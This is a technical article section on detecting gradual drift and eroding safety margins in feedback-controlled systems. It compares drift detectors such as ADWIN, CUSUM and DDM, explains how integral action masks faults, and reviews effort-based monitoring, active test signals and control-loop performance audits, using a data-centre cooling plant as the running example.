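Bifet and Gavaldà also analyzed ADWIN on a ramp. If the values rise by α per step, the averages of the two halves of a window of length n differ by αn/2. The threshold ε for equal halves is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the difference reaches ε when n is proportional to α^(−2/3), apart from a slowly varying logarithm. The window settles at that length and then follows the drift, dropping old values about as fast as new ones arrive. The ramp formula for the fastest possible alarm has the same exponent, so ADWIN's delay has the best possible scaling with slope. But ADWIN discards the record of where the drift began as it drops old values.

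In the paper's illustration, the detector cut its window about 10 steps after the average fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4. When the average fell from 0.8 to 0.2 over 1,000 steps, the detector took about 200 steps to cut the window, and the average had dropped by 0.12 by then.

A test that assumes so little is slow to detect the drift in the cooling plant. Suppose temperatures from 20 to 30 °C are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the window already holds 1,000 normal days, and δ is 0.002, a common choice. Ignoring random variation, the formula above gives a first cut at about day 520, with 0.4 °C of margin left. Software normally uses a tighter formula that accounts for the measured scatter, which brings the first cut forward to about day 200, with 2.0 °C left. Gan's EWMA chart, which starts from a known mean and standard deviation, detects the drift in 53 days on average.

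### Benchmarks on gradual drift

Published judgements of these detectors conflict. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* reports that ADWIN is widely considered the gold standard among error-based detectors for both gradual and sudden drift, but *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) calls it blind to gradual drift. Opinion on the Page-Hinkley test is also split. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) faults it for needing a large accumulated error before it responds.

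Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that most did worse on gradual drift. ADWIN found the most drifts but gave more false alarms than most of the others, while DDM and Page-Hinkley gave few false alarms but responded slowly. They also ran three detectors on one artificial gradual stream while changing the model that supplied the errors. The models were naive Bayes, which is a simple probability model, a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces branches that have begun to fail.

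| Model supplying the errors | Detector | Mean delay (readings) | Drifts missed | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 40% | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 2,858 | 60% | 91,195 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 2,689 | 70% | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 603 | 20% | 6,846 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 975 | 40% | 70,801 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 711 | 40% | 1,408 |
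| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 405 | 30% | 4,365 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 841 | 30% | 28,891 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 358 | 80% | 23,130 |

Changing the model raises DDM's false-alarm rate from one in 238,456 readings to one in 1,408, so a detector's published false-alarm rate is a poor guide to its rate on a different learner. The short delays can also mislead, because they cover only the drifts that the detector found. DDM has the shortest delay in the table in the case where it missed four out of five drifts.

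Cerqueira and colleagues obtained much worse results. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, added artificial drifts of four kinds, and tuned each detector on the datasets they were not testing. For gradual drift, the ranges across the four kinds were:

| Detector | Drifts detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| CUSUM | 2–17% | 2–13% |
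| DDM | 69–89% | 4–8% |
| Page-Hinkley | 1–9% | 1–12% |
| SEED | 19–87% | 9–33% |

SEED, which compares blocks of data within a window, was among the best of the 14 detectors tested, yet at least two-thirds of its alarms were false. DDM found most of the drifts, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. ADWIN did far better on artificial streams, with a combined score for detection and precision of 0.54 out of 1 on two of the three gradual streams. Older comparisons relied mostly on artificial streams, which may account for some of ADWIN's reputation.

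In their tests, Cerqueira and colleagues use "gradual" to mean a period in which readings from an old and a new situation are mixed, with the new ones becoming steadily more frequent. They did not test what they call incremental drift, a continuous movement through intermediate states. Margin erosion is usually incremental. Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, list 11 earlier experimental studies, of which only three included incremental drift.

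The transitions are also short. The last column below assumes one reading every five minutes.

| Test | Length of the gradual change | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Bifet and Gavaldà's illustration | 1,000 readings | 3.5 days |
| Dasari | 1,000 readings | 3.5 days |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | 500–2,500 readings | 1.7–8.7 days |
| 2022 comparison of detectors | 500–20,000 readings | 1.7–69 days |
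| Ramp in the cooling plant | 172,800 readings | 600 days |

At one reading a day, 1,000 readings would take almost three years. The benchmark changes are also very large. In Dasari's artificial stream, the error rate of a model left unchanged rose from about 24% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Of these studies, only the 2022 comparison, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, varied the transition length widely. ADWIN performed best overall, and transitions shorter than 10,000 readings barely affected its delay. At 10,000 and 20,000 readings, the false-alarm rate of the error-based detectors reached as high as 1.0, meaning that at worst they flagged every batch that contained no drift. The paper expresses doubt that such detectors can be used where conditions change slowly. None of these studies tested a change as slow as the cooling plant's, and the trend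 with length gives no reason to expect better results there.

### When the monitored model relearns

Much of the disagreement about ADWIN comes from whether the classifiers kept learning during the experiments. In the 2022 comparison, the classifiers stayed fixed after their initial training, so their errors rose and remained high. Cerqueira and colleagues updated their classifier after every reading, so its errors could fall again as it learned the new situation, perhaps before a detector had gathered enough evidence to signal a change.

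Dasari tested ADWIN on the same streams with a model that learned from every reading and with a frozen model. When the model learned from every reading, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of the 27 gradual-drift configurations of the first, three-seed phase. With a frozen model, it triggered only 30% of the retraining runs it was allowed. Accuracy after the drift was 55%, compared with 71% for retraining on a fixed schedule and 50% for never retraining. Continuous learning therefore explains only part of ADWIN's poor performance.

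Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, measured how the signal disappears in an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keeps updating its trees and replaces those that fail. Ordinary updates to the surviving trees absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors after a drift, which left too little of the rise for CUSUM and Page-Hinkley to accumulate. Rises in the error rate of less than 12 percentage points were undetectable at the permitted false-alarm rate.

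The same thing can happen with a simple learner. Suppose the cooling plant forecasts each day's temperature as the average of the previous 30 days. On the ramp, the forecast stays about 0.08 °C, or 0.16 standard deviations, too low. A CUSUM that subtracts 0.25 standard deviations from each forecast error will never accumulate this error, even as the plant warms by 3 °C.

Someone who cares only about accuracy can reasonably welcome this. Dasari found that for a model that learns from every reading, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than doing nothing. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) go further and question the purpose of drift detectors if regular retraining does as well. On a real stream of insect-sensor data with incremental drift, their random forest, retrained at fixed intervals, reached 58.4% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for an adaptive forest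 with built-in drift detectors.

Low prediction error does not guarantee a wide safety margin. If a controller forecasts 26.5 °C and the temperature reaches 26.5 °C, the error is zero, but only 0.5 °C of margin remains. The controller's reward may even have improved. Iovine and colleagues define drift detection as one-sided, so only worsening performance should raise an alarm. Under that definition, a loss of margin that saves energy counts as an improvement.

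Keeping a frozen copy of the model can restore some of the signal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, added a small learning component to frozen forecasting models and monitored its errors. The learning component absorbed a lasting change within 96 steps, the length of one forecast, while the frozen model's errors stayed high enough for later detection. Monitoring the learning component's errors also caused false alarms in all 135 runs on clean data. One cause was that successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, which made the errors strongly dependent. In a controlled test with no real change, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59.

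A frozen forecaster helps detect changes in the plant's response, such as those caused by scale building up in a heat exchanger. It may miss a controller's shift to warmer settings, because a good forecaster that receives those settings as inputs will still predict the temperature correctly. To catch that shift, the operator has to give the detector the inlet temperature itself, or its distance to 27 °C, instead of the forecast error.

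## Watching the controller's effort when feedback hides the fault

A chart of the inlet temperature can catch a controller that drifts toward warmer settings, but it will miss a heat exchanger that slowly fouls, because the controller keeps the temperature constant by opening the cooling valve further. Some control engineers therefore consider the output, the quantity that the loop holds steady, the wrong signal to watch. They prefer control effort, the commands that the controller sends to its valves and motors. Chowdhury and Jiang take the strongest position in *A New Technique for Fast Detection of Progressive Faults*, arguing that the command is the best place to look for a slow fault in every closed loop, and that this matters more the better the controller works.

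A feedback loop that hides fouling is working as designed. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) lists the standard reasons for using feedback, which include reducing the effect of outside disturbances on the output and making the system less sensitive to changes in the plant. Fouling is a change in the plant.

### How integral action hides a disturbance

Many industrial controllers use integral action, which means that they keep changing their command for as long as any error remains. Let y be the inlet temperature's distance above the setpoint and u the valve's opening beyond its usual position. Let d be the warming that a disturbance would cause without any correction, and g the cooling from each extra point of valve opening. Then

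y = d − gu

and integral action changes u at the rate ky, where the constant k sets how quickly the controller responds. The valve comes to rest only when y = 0, and at that point

u = d/g

The disturbance has vanished from the temperature and reappeared in full in the valve position.

The disturbance does leave a trace in the temperature. After a sudden disturbance, y starts at d and decays exponentially with a time constant of 1/(gk). If that constant is one hour, y falls below 2% of d within four hours, so a daily reading will usually miss it. If the disturbance grows steadily instead, y settles at the amount the disturbance grows in one time constant. For growth of 0.005 °C a day, that is about 0.0002 °C, while daily temperature readings scatter by 0.5 °C. No statistical test could detect an error that small within the life of the plant.

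A biased sensor is worse. If the sensor reads b too high, the controller acts on y + b and comes to rest when the reading, rather than the temperature, is at the setpoint:

y = −b and u = (d + b)/g

Suppose that each point of valve opening cools the air by 0.2 °C, and that the sensor's reading falls a further 0.05 °C below the true temperature every month. After 20 months, the reading is still 24.0 °C but the true temperature is 25.0 °C, and a third of the 3 °C margin has gone. The valve has closed by five points, so an operator who watched only for rising effort would miss the fault and see only that the plant cost less to run.

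*Physical AI* (2026) gives the general form of this result for linear loops. An output disturbance reaches the output multiplied by a factor S, and a measurement error reaches it multiplied by −T, where S + T = 1. Integral action makes S zero for constant signals, so T must be one. A loop that completely removes constant disturbances therefore also shifts the output by the full amount of any constant sensor error.

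In the cooling plant, four slow changes would look like this:

| Slow change | Temperature reading | True temperature | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling reduces capacity | Flat | Flat | Rises |
| Sensor reads increasingly low | Flat | Rises | Falls |
| Controller learns warmer settings | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Milder weather reduces the load | Flat | Flat | Falls |

The valve opening adds a lot of information to the thermometer reading, but the second and fourth rows look the same from these two measurements alone. A second thermometer would distinguish them.

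### Forty months at a constant temperature

Suppose fouling removes one percentage point of the cooling plant's original capacity each month. The valve starts 60% open, and coolant flow is proportional to the opening. The plant therefore needs 60% of its original capacity, so after m months the valve must be open by a fraction 60/(100 − m).

| Month | Capacity (% of original) | Valve opening | Reserve (points of original capacity) | Average inlet temperature |
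|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 24.0 °C |
| 10 | 90 | 67% | 30 | 24.0 °C |
| 20 | 80 | 75% | 20 | 24.0 °C |
| 30 | 70 | 86% | 10 | 24.0 °C |
| 40 | 60 | 100% | 0 | 24.0 °C |
| 41 | 59 | 100% | None | Rising |

The temperature stays flat for more than three years and starts to rise only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer correct it. The valve opening increases from the start, by 0.6 points in the first month and 1.6 points in the last month before the valve is fully open. If its daily average scatters by 3 points, the earlier formula for a ramp gives a detection delay of about 93 days, or about 190 days if successive days are strongly correlated (φ = 0.8). Either delay leaves the operator nearly three years to arrange a cleaning.

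The forty-month estimate is also optimistic because it is based on a constant load. If the hottest days need 20% more cooling than the average, the valve will be fully open on those days by month 28, when its average opening is only 83%. The useful measure is therefore the reserve left at peak load.

The same sequence can take only minutes in an aircraft. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet lost thrust on its outermost right engine, and the autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate. For about 73 seconds, the aircraft stayed within a few degrees of level while the wheel went from 7° to 22.9°, the most the autopilot could command. The aircraft then began to roll right. About a minute later, it had banked to 64°, and it fell roughly 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. According to the accident findings in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, the autopilot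 "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The bank angle gave almost no warning, but the wheel's movement would have given anyone watching it more than a minute.

An effort signal helps only if someone looks at it. In January 2021, a Boeing 737 crashed after take-off from Jakarta. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that the right engine stayed at full power while the automatic throttle reduced the left, and that the uneven thrust turned the aircraft left even as the autopilot moved the wing surfaces to roll it right. The investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, list inadequate monitoring by the crew among the causes. The design researcher Donald Norman, in *Essays & Articles*, argued in 1990 that automation should give its operators feedback continually. For the cooling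 plant, that would mean showing the valve opening on the same screen as the temperature.

### Effort and error together

Chowdhury and Jiang tested their claim on a simulated 747. At 4 seconds, they started a slow fault in the motor that moves the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, and they counted it as a failure from 10 seconds. They compared the aircraft's speed, an output, and the elevator command with the predictions of a fault-free model. The slowest fault was detectable from the speed at 10 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 32.5%, and from the command at 7 seconds, with a rate of 22.5%. Filtering out the measurement noise cut these rates to 7.5% and 2.5%. The comparison depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and of its controller.

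Effort is hard to judge without such a model, because a loop also works harder when it has more to do. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, get around this by pairing effort with error. They divide the record into time windows and calculate two numbers for each. The control energy E is the square of the command, added up over the window, and J is a similar total of the tracking error, the gap between the target and the measured output. In a healthy loop, the two rise and fall together. A straight line fitted to 100 seconds of healthy simulation,

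J = 0.175 + 0.0000126 E

explained about 92% of the variation in J. In service, they subtract the line's prediction from the measured J and run change tests, including CUSUM, on what is left. They interpret a deviation that soon disappears as a disturbance and one that persists as drift.

Baldo and colleagues simulated drift by adding a growing error to the measured output. In one run, the drift grew to more than five times the largest target value. The tracking error hardly changed, while the command climbed steadily. They used much smaller drifts for the detection tests. CUSUM raised an alarm at about 40 seconds when the maximum drift was 1, equal to the standard deviation of the target signal, and promptly when it was 3. It raised no alarm on the healthy run. The drift shifted the line relating tracking performance to energy use without changing its slope, so the same performance required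 more energy.

This demonstration tests the idea under fairly favourable conditions, with a simple fixed-setting controller running a linear plant with three state variables. The results come from single runs and do not include a false-alarm rate. The simulated drift also enters the loop where a sensor error would. If it represents a sensor error, the true output was moving away from its target throughout, while the sensor reading stayed close to it. The method would still raise an alarm, but the operator could not tell from it whether the plant or the sensor had changed.

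The choice of target signal is a larger obstacle for a cooling plant. Baldo and colleagues made the target jump at random 20 times a second to keep the loop from settling, because the points for E and J would otherwise sit too close together to fit a slope. A data centre holds one temperature for months, so its tracking error would add almost no information. The method would then amount to charting effort, preferably with a correction for load.

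### When the controller changes its own effort

Baldo and colleagues leave the effect of retuning the controller to future work. A continuously learning controller keeps retuning itself, and this can stop a fault from showing in the effort signal too. Suppose that, during the first ten months of fouling, the cooling plant's controller learns to use more outside air at night, which cuts the cooling needed from the valve by a tenth. The plant then needs 54% of its original capacity and has 90% available, so the valve is 54/90, or 60%, open, as it was at the start. The temperature and the effort are both flat, although the plant has lost a tenth of its capacity.

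A more robust signal is the plant's output per unit of control effort. In this example, each point of valve opening now removes only 90% as much heat as it did when the exchanger was clean, whichever version of the controller set the opening. To calculate this, the operator must measure the heat removed, usually with a flow meter and two thermometers. The ratio also corrects for load, so a mild month no longer looks like a change in the plant.

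The operator should record the commanded effort, because the delivered effort can look normal despite a fault. If a worn actuator delivers only a fraction of the commanded effort, feedback raises the command until the delivered effort returns to its previous level. Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, use commanded power for this reason. On a simulated six-joint robot arm, they multiplied each joint's commanded torque by its measured speed and subtracted the value expected from the planned motion. A neural network used these differences to identify the arm's condition (healthy, weak actuator, abnormal friction or vibration) correctly in 84.7% of 3,000 test runs. The same kind of network was correct in 97.2% when it used a signal from a full dynamic model of the arm instead. Simple effort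 signals are easier to compute, but a good model of the machine gives better results where one exists.

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, tried the ratio idea on a real machine, a small hovercraft with two thrust fans. Its controller was a learning controller of a kind, with a neural network that adapted to errors in the model of the craft. They first showed the masking in simulation. They recorded the fan commands from a healthy run, then cut the left fan's thrust by 20% and replayed those commands without feedback. The hovercraft visibly strayed from its route after the second of five waypoints, but with feedback on, it reached all five despite the same fault.

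For the hardware tests, Sconyers and colleagues reduced the left fan's thrust by 0%, 30%, 50% and 70% and drove the same route three times at each level. They compared the craft's measured turning with the turning that the commanded thrusts should have produced, averaged over a sliding window. They used the results to draw a calibration curve that converts this indicator into an estimate of the lost thrust. Longer windows gave steadier but later estimates. The experiment shows that the indicator works on a physical machine under adaptive control. However, all twelve runs used fixed fault levels, so they cannot show how soon the indicator would catch a slowly growing fault. The smallest fault was also larger than the one in the masking simulation.

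In a much larger experiment, reported in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a four-rotor drone 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% of a propeller blade missing. The drone reliably lost control at about 30% damage, and sometimes at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10%, its flight path stayed close to that of a healthy drone, but each reading of its rotor speeds resembled the previous one more closely. This is typical of a system that recovers more slowly from small upsets as it approaches instability.

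At 10% damage, this resemblance between successive readings was stronger for a damaged drone than for a healthy one in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. The effect at 10% is real but too weak to judge a single flight by. The method also requires a record of healthy behaviour for comparison, and it does not show how close the drone is to instability. But like Chowdhury and Jiang, van Beers and colleagues recommend monitoring the variables between the controller and the plant.

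### Test signals

All these methods are passive, meaning they rely on ordinary operation to reveal a fault. Niemann (2012), in *A Model-Based Approach to Fault-Tolerant Control*, points out that they can miss a fault that ordinary operation does not excite. In active fault diagnosis, the engineer adds a small known signal to the controller's command and looks for its effect. Niemann uses a sine wave and a monitoring signal that the wave does not affect while the plant is healthy. If the plant changes, a wave of the same frequency appears in the monitoring signal. The monitor multiplies this signal by a sine and a cosine of that frequency, which turns the wave into a constant offset, and a CUSUM then accumulates the offset.

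The choice of input can greatly affect how quickly a fault is detected. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) describes a simulation that applied 196 constant inputs to a system with the same fault and graded the detection times on a scale from one step to 42 or more. Baldo and colleagues describe a more drastic method by Stoustrup and Niemann, who temporarily change the controller so that the loop is stable if the plant is healthy and unstable if it is faulty. If there is a fault, the output starts to diverge, which quickly reveals it.

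Each of these methods disturbs the plant. Baldo and colleagues call injected signals promising but risky in normal operation, and Niemann describes the design as a trade-off between fast detection and a small effect on the output. In the cooling plant, suppose the operator moves the valve back and forth, fast enough that the controller does not cancel the movement. With a clean exchanger, this swings the inlet temperature by 0.2 °C either way. After a 20% loss of capacity, the swing is 0.16 °C. If five-minute readings scatter independently by 0.5 °C, the operator needs about 2,800 of them, or ten days, to measure the 0.04 °C difference to within a third of its size. Halving the swing would disturb the plant less but take four times as long, about 39 days.

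That exchange suits slow erosion, because the operator has months to spare and can use a signal well below the ordinary scatter of the temperature. A learning controller that explores already makes such movements. If the operator logs them separately from the controller's other commands, they can serve as test signals, and the operator doesn't have to add any. A deliberately unstable controller is much harder to justify here, since its main advantage is speed.

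The risk grows as the margin shrinks. A swing of 0.2 °C uses a fifteenth of a 3 °C margin but half of a 0.4 °C margin. In the fouling example, the valve is already 98% open in month 39, so the operator could make a sizeable test movement only by closing it. That would warm the servers when the plant has almost no capacity left to cool them again.

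## Auditing control loops from routine data

Engineers can use test signals, plant models and long records of healthy operation to check a few important loops, but a large plant has far too many loops to check them all this way. According to Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a refinery, chemical plant or paper mill typically had 500 to 5,000 controllers around 2000, and each control engineer looked after 200 to 400 of them. A dynamic model of a single loop cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering work, and far fewer than 1% of loops had one. Engineers often examined a loop only after an operator complained about it.

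Process companies therefore use software that automatically grades every loop from data the control system already collects. Engineers call this control performance assessment. Its best-known score compares each loop with the best performance theoretically possible for that loop, so it doesn't require records from when the loop was working well.

### What an audit checks

An audit uses the setpoint, the measurement and the controller's command to the valve. The mean and variance of the tracking error show how well the loop holds its target. The audit also records how long the loop was in manual mode, with an operator setting the valve, and how long the command was saturated, or stuck at one end of its range.

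Audits also look for oscillation, and a common cause is a sticking valve. *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) describes how friction holds the valve stem still while the controller's command builds up, until the stem jumps to a new position. The controller then pushes it back and the cycle repeats. Few plants measure stem position, so the software has to infer sticking from other signals. On a plot of the measurement against the command, a sticking valve traces a loop with sharp corners, while poor tuning or an outside disturbance traces an ellipse. Essinger, Venkat and Bauer built a detector on this difference in *Seamless Implementation of a Novel Valves Stiction Detection Algorithm*. The detector found six of seven confirmed cases of sticking and wrongly flagged one of six loops that had other problems.

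A sticking valve does not always impair its control loop. Desborough and Miller report a trial at a refinery in Durban in which all seven valves failed the usual 1% limit on sticking and play, but only three were limiting their loops' performance. In other cases, one valve can disturb much of a plant. Thornhill, Huang and Shah (2003), in *Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control*, analysed data from an Eastman Chemical plant where the cycling of a single valve had spread to many flow and level loops. The cycling stopped when the company repaired the valve.

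### The Harris index

Some loops face larger disturbances than others, so variance alone does not show whether a controller is performing badly. In 1989, the chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed a benchmark that accounts for this. The Harris index is the lowest variance any controller could reach, divided by the actual variance.

Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, derive the lowest variance from the process delay. If a valve movement takes d samples to affect the measurement, no feedback controller can correct a disturbance during its first d samples. The tracking error y is the sum of the latest random shock and what remains of earlier ones:

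y(n) = a(n) + h₁a(n − 1) + h₂a(n − 2) + …

where the shocks a are independent with variance σ², and hᵢ is the fraction of a shock still present i samples later. Feedback cannot change the terms up to h_(d−1). An ideal controller would cancel all the later ones, so the index is

η = (1 + h₁² + … + h_(d−1)²) / (1 + h₁² + h₂² + …)

A value of 1 means no controller could reduce the variance further, and a value near 0 means most of the variance is avoidable. Some software reports one minus this number.

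An engineer who knows the delay can estimate η without an experiment by fitting a model that forecasts each error from errors at least d samples old. The controller had time to remove whatever the model can predict, so the variance of the model's residuals is the minimum variance. Dividing it by the variance of y gives η.

Suppose that the delay is two samples and that each error is φ times the previous one plus a fresh shock. Then hᵢ = φⁱ, and the best forecast from two samples back is φ²y(n − 2). The minimum variance is (1 + φ²)σ² and the actual variance is σ²/(1 − φ²), which gives

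η = (1 + φ²)(1 − φ²) = 1 − φ⁴

The index is 0.76 for φ = 0.7 and 0.34 for φ = 0.9. A deviation halves in about two samples in the first case and in six or seven in the second, so a falling index can indicate that a loop is growing sluggish. The example somewhat overstates the controller's effect, because h₁ also rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and no controller can affect h₁ when the delay is two samples. If h₁ stays at 0.7 and each later term is 0.9 times the one before it, the index falls only to 0.42.

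Fouling in the cooling plant would have a smaller effect of the same kind. If each point of valve opening delivers 20% less cooling, the loop corrects its errors roughly 20% more slowly, and the index falls from 0.76 to about 0.70. A single audit could not confirm such a small fall, because the index can vary widely from day to day. In *On Evaluating Control Performance on Large Data Sets*, Horch and Heiber analysed 20 pulp-mill loops once a day for more than a year, using about 20 minutes of data each time. One loop that normally performed well had a very low index on some days, and another loop's index ranged over the whole scale. They recommend following the trend over many data sets, which might reveal a fall of 0.06 over several months.

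The index can also change while the controller stays the same. Thornhill and colleagues show that it depends on whether the disturbance is random or periodic. In eight tests on a pilot plant, the index during a setpoint change bore no relation to the index in steady operation. Data from a learning controller that chooses a new setpoint every five minutes would mix the two conditions. Reaching the minimum variance can also require violent valve movements, which wear out the valve. Harris and Seppala describe milder benchmarks that give the controller a few extra samples to respond.

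### What the surveys found

Desborough and Miller graded 26,000 PID controllers, the simple feedback controllers that run almost all industrial loops, by combining the minimum-variance benchmark with a measure of oscillation. They rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% were "open loop", meaning they were in manual mode or saturated for more than 30% of the record.

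Paulonis and Cox (2002), in *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement*, describe a system that Eastman built for itself. It covered more than 14,000 controllers in 40 plants and graded almost 9,000 of them every week. The Eastman grades apply only to loops in automatic mode, so a fair comparison has to leave out the open-loop class from the other survey:

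| Class | Desborough and Miller, without open loops | Paulonis and Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent or best | 25% | 28% |
| Acceptable or good | 25% | 31% |
| Fair | 34% | 31% |
| Poor | 16% | 10% |

Both surveys found that at least four in ten working loops needed improvement, though the results agree only approximately because the class boundaries differ. The open-loop figure is less alarming than it looks. About 30% of Eastman's controllers were in manual mode at any time, but Paulonis and Cox found that the vast majority of these were in manual for reasons unrelated to performance, such as an idle process.

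Later figures are better. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) covers 116 plants that used monitoring software from Nash's company. At these plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, 20% needed retuning and 5% had excessive sticking. Plants that buy such software may maintain their loops better than others do.

For slow deterioration, the most useful part of Eastman's system is its history. In one case, a daily report showed that someone had retuned a level controller on a reactor after more than two years. According to the history, the loop's score had worsened sharply after a plant shutdown and the oscillation test had begun to point to faulty hardware, so the old tuning was probably not to blame. The average error was still only about 1% of the measuring range, which was good enough for the reactor, so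 the fault found by the audit was not yet causing trouble.

Audits also led Eastman to repair or replace hardware on about 40 loops in one area with about 400 active controllers. Over a year, substandard production caused by control problems fell by 53%, and the standard deviation of the product's main specification fell by 38%.

*The current state of control loop performance monitoring* (Bauer, Horch and colleagues, 2016) surveyed industrial users. *An Industrial PID Data Repository for Control Loop Performance Monitoring (CPM)* (Bauer, Auret and colleagues) summarizes the survey and reports that most of the production companies that responded monitored their loops. The most common faults were wrong tuning and sticking valves, followed by worn equipment and faulty sensors. Essinger and colleagues list the survey's reasons why companies do not always use the available methods: false alarms,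 the engineering work each analysis requires, and the difficulty of calculating the savings.

Essinger and colleagues conclude that monitoring software should alert people only when a fault is almost certain, whereas a process alarm must never miss one. A stricter threshold is reasonable for scheduling valve repairs, but it delays detection, which makes an audit a poor substitute for an alarm on a shrinking margin.

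### Auditing predictive and learning controllers

Many plants place a model predictive controller (MPC) above their PID loops. The MPC uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible actions and chooses the best sequence that satisfies the constraints. These controllers also deteriorate. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older trade report, states that many deliver only half of their original value within three years.

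The Harris index, which uses minimum variance as its benchmark, is poorly suited to model predictive controllers. Desborough and Miller consider minimum variance almost irrelevant to a controller meant to push the plant against its constraints. They report that, in the experience of many users, the controller's performance depends more on how operators set those constraints. Researchers have since developed other measures, but *Where Fault Detection and Diagnosis Meets MPC Performance Assessment* (2026) finds that industry applies few of them and that these measures are slow to identify the causes of poor performance.

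Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, replace the theoretical benchmark with a fixed record of acceptable operation. They ran an MPC on a simulated district heating network for 35 days. For windows of 12 hours, they calculated the mean and variance of four quantities: efficiency, cost, constraint violations and heat demand. They then measured how far each new window lay from that record:

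T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the list of eight numbers for the window, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in the record. The covariance allows for relations between the numbers, so a high cost counts for less when demand is also high. If T² stays above 15.51 for three days, reinforcement learning starts to adjust the controller. If that does not help, the system fits a new plant model.

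Mallick and colleagues introduced three changes, each on the third day of a separate simulation. In the first, the network received water 1 °C cooler than the controller had requested. In the second, demand moved slightly outside the range on which they had trained the model, and in the third it moved far outside. Learning restored acceptable operation by about the eighth day in the simulations with cooler water and the small change in demand, but the large change in demand required a new model.

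This is close to an audit of a learning controller, since the reference stays fixed while the controller changes. However, all three changes were sudden, and the test is less suited to gradual drift. With eight normally distributed numbers, T² averages 8 when nothing is wrong. If only one of them drifts, independently of the rest, it has to move about 2.7 standard deviations before the average T² reaches the threshold. Like a Shewhart chart, the test also does not add up small departures over time.

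Another weakness of the constraint violation measure is that it is zero everywhere inside the limits, so a controller could use up nearly all of its margin without changing the measure. Mallick and colleagues mention constraint margins as a quantity engineers could include, and this would be the most valuable addition for detecting erosion.

### Lower variance and a closer setpoint

Companies often reduce variance so that they can operate closer to a limit, as in Phaidra's case for warmer coolant. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* recommends that engineers use this benefit to justify the cost of better control. McBul, of OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, describes operators who keep a "comfort zone" below a limit because of variability, and recommends reducing the variability before moving closer to the limit.

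Desborough and Miller give an example from BP's Grangemouth refinery. An oscillating reactor temperature had made it unsafe to run the program that maximised the feed. A consultant's review found four poorly tuned loops, and the plant retuned them, updated part of the model and changed some temperature constraints. The program could then run again, and throughput rose.

Suppose a limit is 100 units and engineers improve a loop in this way. The index in the table assumes a minimum variance of 0.8.

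| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Harris index | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Setpoint | 94 | 97 |
| Distance to the limit | 6 units, or 3 standard deviations | 3 units, or 3 standard deviations |
| Peak after a sudden upset of 4 units | 98 | 101 |

In routine operation, the plant is as safe as before. If the scatter is normally distributed, about one reading in 740 crosses the limit in both cases. But the index has quadrupled while the largest upset the plant can absorb has halved, and an upset of 4 units would now push the plant past the limit.

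A better controller may correct upsets faster, which would make up for some of the lost distance when an upset develops slowly. It cannot help with a sudden upset, because the disturbance reaches the measurement at full size before any feedback correction can take effect, as the derivation of the index shows.

The index can even stay constant while the margin shrinks. It measures deviations from the setpoint, so if the cooling plant's upper layer raises the setpoint from 24.0 to 26.5 °C and the lower layer holds the new setpoint equally well, the index does not change. The variance of the shocks, σ², also cancels out of the formula, so if every shock doubles, the deviations double but the index stays the same.

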